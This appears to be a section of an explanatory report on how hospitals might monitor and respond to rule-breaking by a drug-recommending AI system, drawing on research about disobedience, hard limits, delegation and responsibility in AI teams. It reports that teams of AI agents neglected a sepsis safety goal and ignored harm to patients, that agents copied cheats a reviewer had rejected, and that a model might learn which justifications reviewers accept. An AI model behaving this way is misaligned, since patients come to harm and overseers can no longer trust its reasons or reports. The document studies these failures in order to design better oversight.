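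*Updating Clinical Risk Stratification Models Using Rank-Based Compatibility* (2023) criticises the score because it depends on where developers set the cut-off between high and low risk and is of limited use when one outcome is much rarer than the other. Rule-breaking is an extreme case of the second problem. If the old recommender handled all 10,000 cases correctly and the new one breaks a rule in 10 of them, C is still 0.999. A hospital should therefore calculate a separate score for each rule, using only cases in which the recommender could have broken it.

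Staff also need to know what has changed. In *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, Hatherley (2025) uses the term *update opacity* for cases where users cannot understand how or why an update has changed a system's behaviour. For example, a doctor works at two hospitals that use the same diagnostic system. Each hospital has updated its copy with data from its own patients, so the doctor gets different diagnoses for two patients with the same symptoms and history. The doctor cannot tell which diagnosis is right just by knowing which version is newer.

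Well-chosen examples can help people spot harmful changes to an agent. In *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025), 280 people corrected an agent in a simple grid game over five rounds. After each round the agent changed, sometimes for the worse, and most participants saw the old and new versions side by side before choosing one. Those who saw both versions in the situation they had just corrected chose correctly for 42 per cent of the harmful updates, compared with 73 per cent for those who saw the situation in which the two versions' scores differed most. Both groups were about equally satisfied with the demonstrations, so asking staff whether they liked a briefing won't show whether it worked.

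Before a new version of the recommender goes live, the hospital could run both versions on stored cases and show staff the cases where the recommendations differ most in their consequences. The monitor can pick out cases where only the new version breaks a rule.

### Four kinds of disobedience

Once a pharmacist has confirmed a breach, the right response depends on why it happened. Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, define disobedience as intentional violation of a norm and distinguish four types:

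| Type | Their example | Response | A possible case in a hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct violation | A driverless taxi speeds to save time | Sanction it and audit the monitoring | The recommender proposes the reserved drug because patients recover slightly faster |
| Justified exception | A taxi speeds because its passenger has a medical emergency | Record the breach but waive the sanction | A doctor gives the reserved drug to a patient who is allergic to the alternatives, a case the protocol left out |
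| Civil disobedience | Activists openly post banned images that promote breast cancer checks | Sanction it, and record the protest as a reason to review the rule | Doctors openly break a rule they think harms patients, and report each case to the committee |
| Trolling | A car owner speeds to show off being rich enough to ignore fines | Sanction it and keep it out of the reform process | A user provokes the recommender into forbidden proposals and posts them online |

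Unintentional violations form a separate group. They usually get a milder response, along with better information about the rules.

Their system handles each possible breach in three stages. It first determines which norms applied and whether someone broke them. It then classifies the breach by the reason offered, whether the evidence supports that reason, and whether the offender made the breach public. Finally, it sends the case to the matching response. A breach that fits no other category counts as a direct violation, even if the offender gives an excuse that the evidence doesn't support.

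Slavkovik and colleagues also keep the norms separate from the policy for enforcing them. Their justified exceptions are ones the protocol does not include, so each still counts as a breach. The breach stays in the record even when nobody is punished, so the committee can see if it has waived the same rule 30 times in a month.

The scheme suits people better than software. A doctor can protest against a rule and accept the consequences, but it is unclear what it would mean for a recommender to welcome a sanction. A language model can also produce a justification for almost anything, and if it learns from reviewers' responses, it may learn which justifications they accept. The hospital should therefore check each reason against evidence that the recommender did not supply. The scheme is untested. Slavkovik and colleagues assume that the institution makes no mistakes, and leave appeals against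 its decisions to future work.

### The guide dog and the case for hard limits

In another of their justified exceptions, a user tells a robot guide dog to cross because the light is green, but the robot detects a car running the red light and moves away from the road. Real guide dogs learn to do this too, and *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) uses them to distinguish degrees of disobedience. A system with little autonomy may question an unclear instruction, one with more may refuse a command, and one with still more may briefly take control, as when a dog pulls its handler away from an obstacle.

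*The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (2026) mathematically models a human leader and a follower that knows more about the dangers. The follower's best strategy reaches the goal without harm if a safe path exists, and still prevents harm if none does. The paper acknowledges that real streets change from moment to moment and that AI systems make mistakes.

A guide dog's refusal usually does little harm because its handler can wait on the pavement, but refusing to treat a patient with sepsis may be fatal. A hospital could therefore let the recommender withhold a recommendation it judges dangerous, as long as it calls a doctor at once. The hospital should not let it carry out a forbidden treatment on its own judgement. The guide dog example supports letting software stop, but gives much less support to letting it break a safety rule.

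For people, the hospital could go further and make violations impossible (regimentation). Slavkovik and colleagues argue against doing this everywhere. Outside a small and controlled environment, nobody can list every situation in advance, so some situations will call for breaking a rule. Making every violation impossible also loses information, because disobedience can reveal that a rule is bad and unintentional violations can reveal that people don't know the rule. They warn that as more of life becomes digital, where constraining people is easier, designers will be tempted to replace norms with constraints, which can violate basic rights and make society less safe.

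The case for hard limits is strongest where harm is irreversible. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people can't reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing outputs alone, and that oversight has to happen while the system is running. A later review can't help a patient who has already received penicillin despite an allergy. The web agent in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' studies takes a middle course by asking for the user's approval before any irreversible action.

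If the hospital blocks every flagged action, it stops 9 breaches and about 200 legitimate actions a day. That is worthwhile only if a breach does more than 22 times as much harm as a needless block. With the second check, it blocks 8.1 breaches and 10 legitimate actions, and the threshold falls to about 1.2 times. Hard limits therefore belong on rules with precise conditions and reliable labels, such as a recorded allergy. Even then, an emergency override, with a recorded reason, would let doctors treat a patient whose allergy entry is wrong.

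### Managers that hand over control

A team can also respond to a breach by changing who is in charge. Fuchs, Passarella and Conti (2024), in *Optimizing Delegation in Collaborative Human-AI Hybrid Teams*, trained a manager by reinforcement learning to choose between a human and an AI driver in a simulation. The chosen driver keeps control until the car breaks a constraint, for instance by getting too close to another vehicle. The manager then chooses again, and may keep the same driver. It learns from what it can observe, without access to either driver's goals. When one driver was much better, the manager learned to choose that driver more often. In some cases where the drivers were more evenly matched, the team scored up to about 187 per cent of what the better driver scored alone.

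Fuchs, Passarella and Conti (2024), in *Optimizing Risk-averse Human-AI Hybrid Teams*, tested such a manager in small grid worlds where they could calculate the best possible result. The manager's reward for a run that reached the goal was

R = 1 − tanh(νρ)

where ρ is the number of interventions, ν sets how much each one counts, and tanh is a function that rises from 0 and levels off at 1. With ν at 0.1, a successful run with two interventions earns 0.80 and one with ten earns 0.24. In most cases the manager's choices were optimal or close to it.

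This penalty doesn't lead the manager to ignore violations, because fixed constraints trigger the interventions and the manager only chooses who takes over. But an intervention comes only after a constraint is violated, which is too late to prevent irreversible harm unless people set the constraint well short of the danger. The models also leave out the time a person needs to understand the situation. For example, a doctor who takes over from the recommender mid-treatment has to read the notes first.

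Language models may eventually manage whole projects. *Orchestrating Human-AI Teams* (2025) tested them as managers of simulated teams and found that they struggled to simultaneously achieve goals, respect constraints and limit the time taken.

### Explicit commitments

Team members can state in advance what they owe one another, instead of having a manager assign control. *Towards autonomous normative multi-agent systems for Human-AI software engineering teams* (Dam, Mahala and colleagues, 2025) proposes this for teams of programmers and AI agents. The paper defines a commitment C(x, y, r, u) as a promise by x to y to bring about u if r happens. For example, a testing agent might promise a coding agent test results once the coding agent submits a change. If the testing agent breaks this promise, the system automatically creates a new commitment, which might assign the work to another agent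 or refer it to a human reviewer.

People make commitments in the same form. When a team leader says a review will take no more than 24 hours, a language model turns the remark into a commitment the system can track. On the ward, the pharmacist on duty could promise the treating doctor to review any urgent flag within ten minutes. If ten minutes passed without a review, the duty would go to the doctor on call. An automaton can check this like any other deadline, so the hospital would also be monitoring whether its staff respond to the monitor's flags in time.

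Dam and colleagues have built the main parts of the individual agents, but have only planned the rules between agents and the studies with professional developers. The language model could turn a casual remark into a promise nobody meant to make, so people should confirm any commitment that binds them.

### Putting someone in charge of safety

Commitments cover only the duties that someone has thought of. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, studied what happens to the remaining duties in teams of only AI agents. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. They had a safety goal of catching at least 95 per cent of cases and a business goal of spending no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Nobody could meet both goals, so the task tested which one the agents would sacrifice.

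A single agent usually put more weight on safety than a team of one manager and eight coders running on the same model. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught by the team's program was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by the single agent's. With two older models, the gap was 1 to 5 points. But on a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models. Testing a model alone therefore doesn't show how a team of its copies will behave.

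Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to *diffusion of responsibility*. Agents in a team tested the complete program less often, and when they noticed patients coming to harm, they more often ignored it or left it to someone else. The table compares several arrangements with the basic team on the sepsis task. The last column gives the share of each gain that disappeared once the researchers took into account whether any agent had tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it:

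| Arrangement | Gain in share of sepsis cases caught | Share of gain explained by testing, finding and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 points | 84% |
| Team with a safety lead | 26 points | 76% |
| Team with a safety document | 15 points | 6% |
| Team with both | 32 points | 62% |

The safety lead was a coder responsible for the safety of the whole program, with permission to change any part of it. The safety document, which the manager wrote before dividing up the work, seems to have made the agents more cautious in their own parts. Each measure helped on its own, but more for some models than others. Only the combination reliably brought teams back to a single agent's level on the sepsis task. On the news task, it closed only part of the gap for one model.

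Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the researchers told the reviewers to look for safety problems. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety did not close the gap on the sepsis task either. In Vaid's experiments, too, agents copied cheats that a reviewer had rejected.

The explanation is less certain than the effect because it relies on another language model's labels of the agents' behaviour, and that model had been given the outcome of each run before it read the transcripts. It had to support each label with a quotation, which limits the bias but may not remove it. All the agents were Claude models, and no people took part.

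The findings may carry over to mixed teams, because psychologists first described diffusion of responsibility in people. In the 1960s, John Darley and Bibb Latané studied why bystanders fail to help in emergencies. Flags sent to a shared inbox could go unanswered for the same reason, so the table of tasks assigns them to one named pharmacist. That pharmacist also needs the authority to stop an order from any department, just as the safety lead could change any part of the program.

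But giving people a job title doesn't make them more attentive. The AI safety lead could test the whole program without getting tired, whereas the participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study each had sole charge of a small program and still missed most of the silent faults. A junior pharmacist may also hesitate to overrule a senior doctor, which isn't a problem in a team of identical agents.

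*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) reports three experiments in which one person worked with a lead agent and several other agents. Between 59 and 68 per cent of corrections involved at least two participants in making, finding or fixing the error. The agents often found problems in code and logs, while the person checked whether the results made physical sense. The person's own errors were mostly slips. Once, the person said that the team had not collected any data yet, and the lead agent pointed to the files. A ward could divide its checking similarly. The monitor would compare what doctors believe about earlier treatment with the record, and doctors would judge whether a treatment that satisfies every rule makes sense for the patient.
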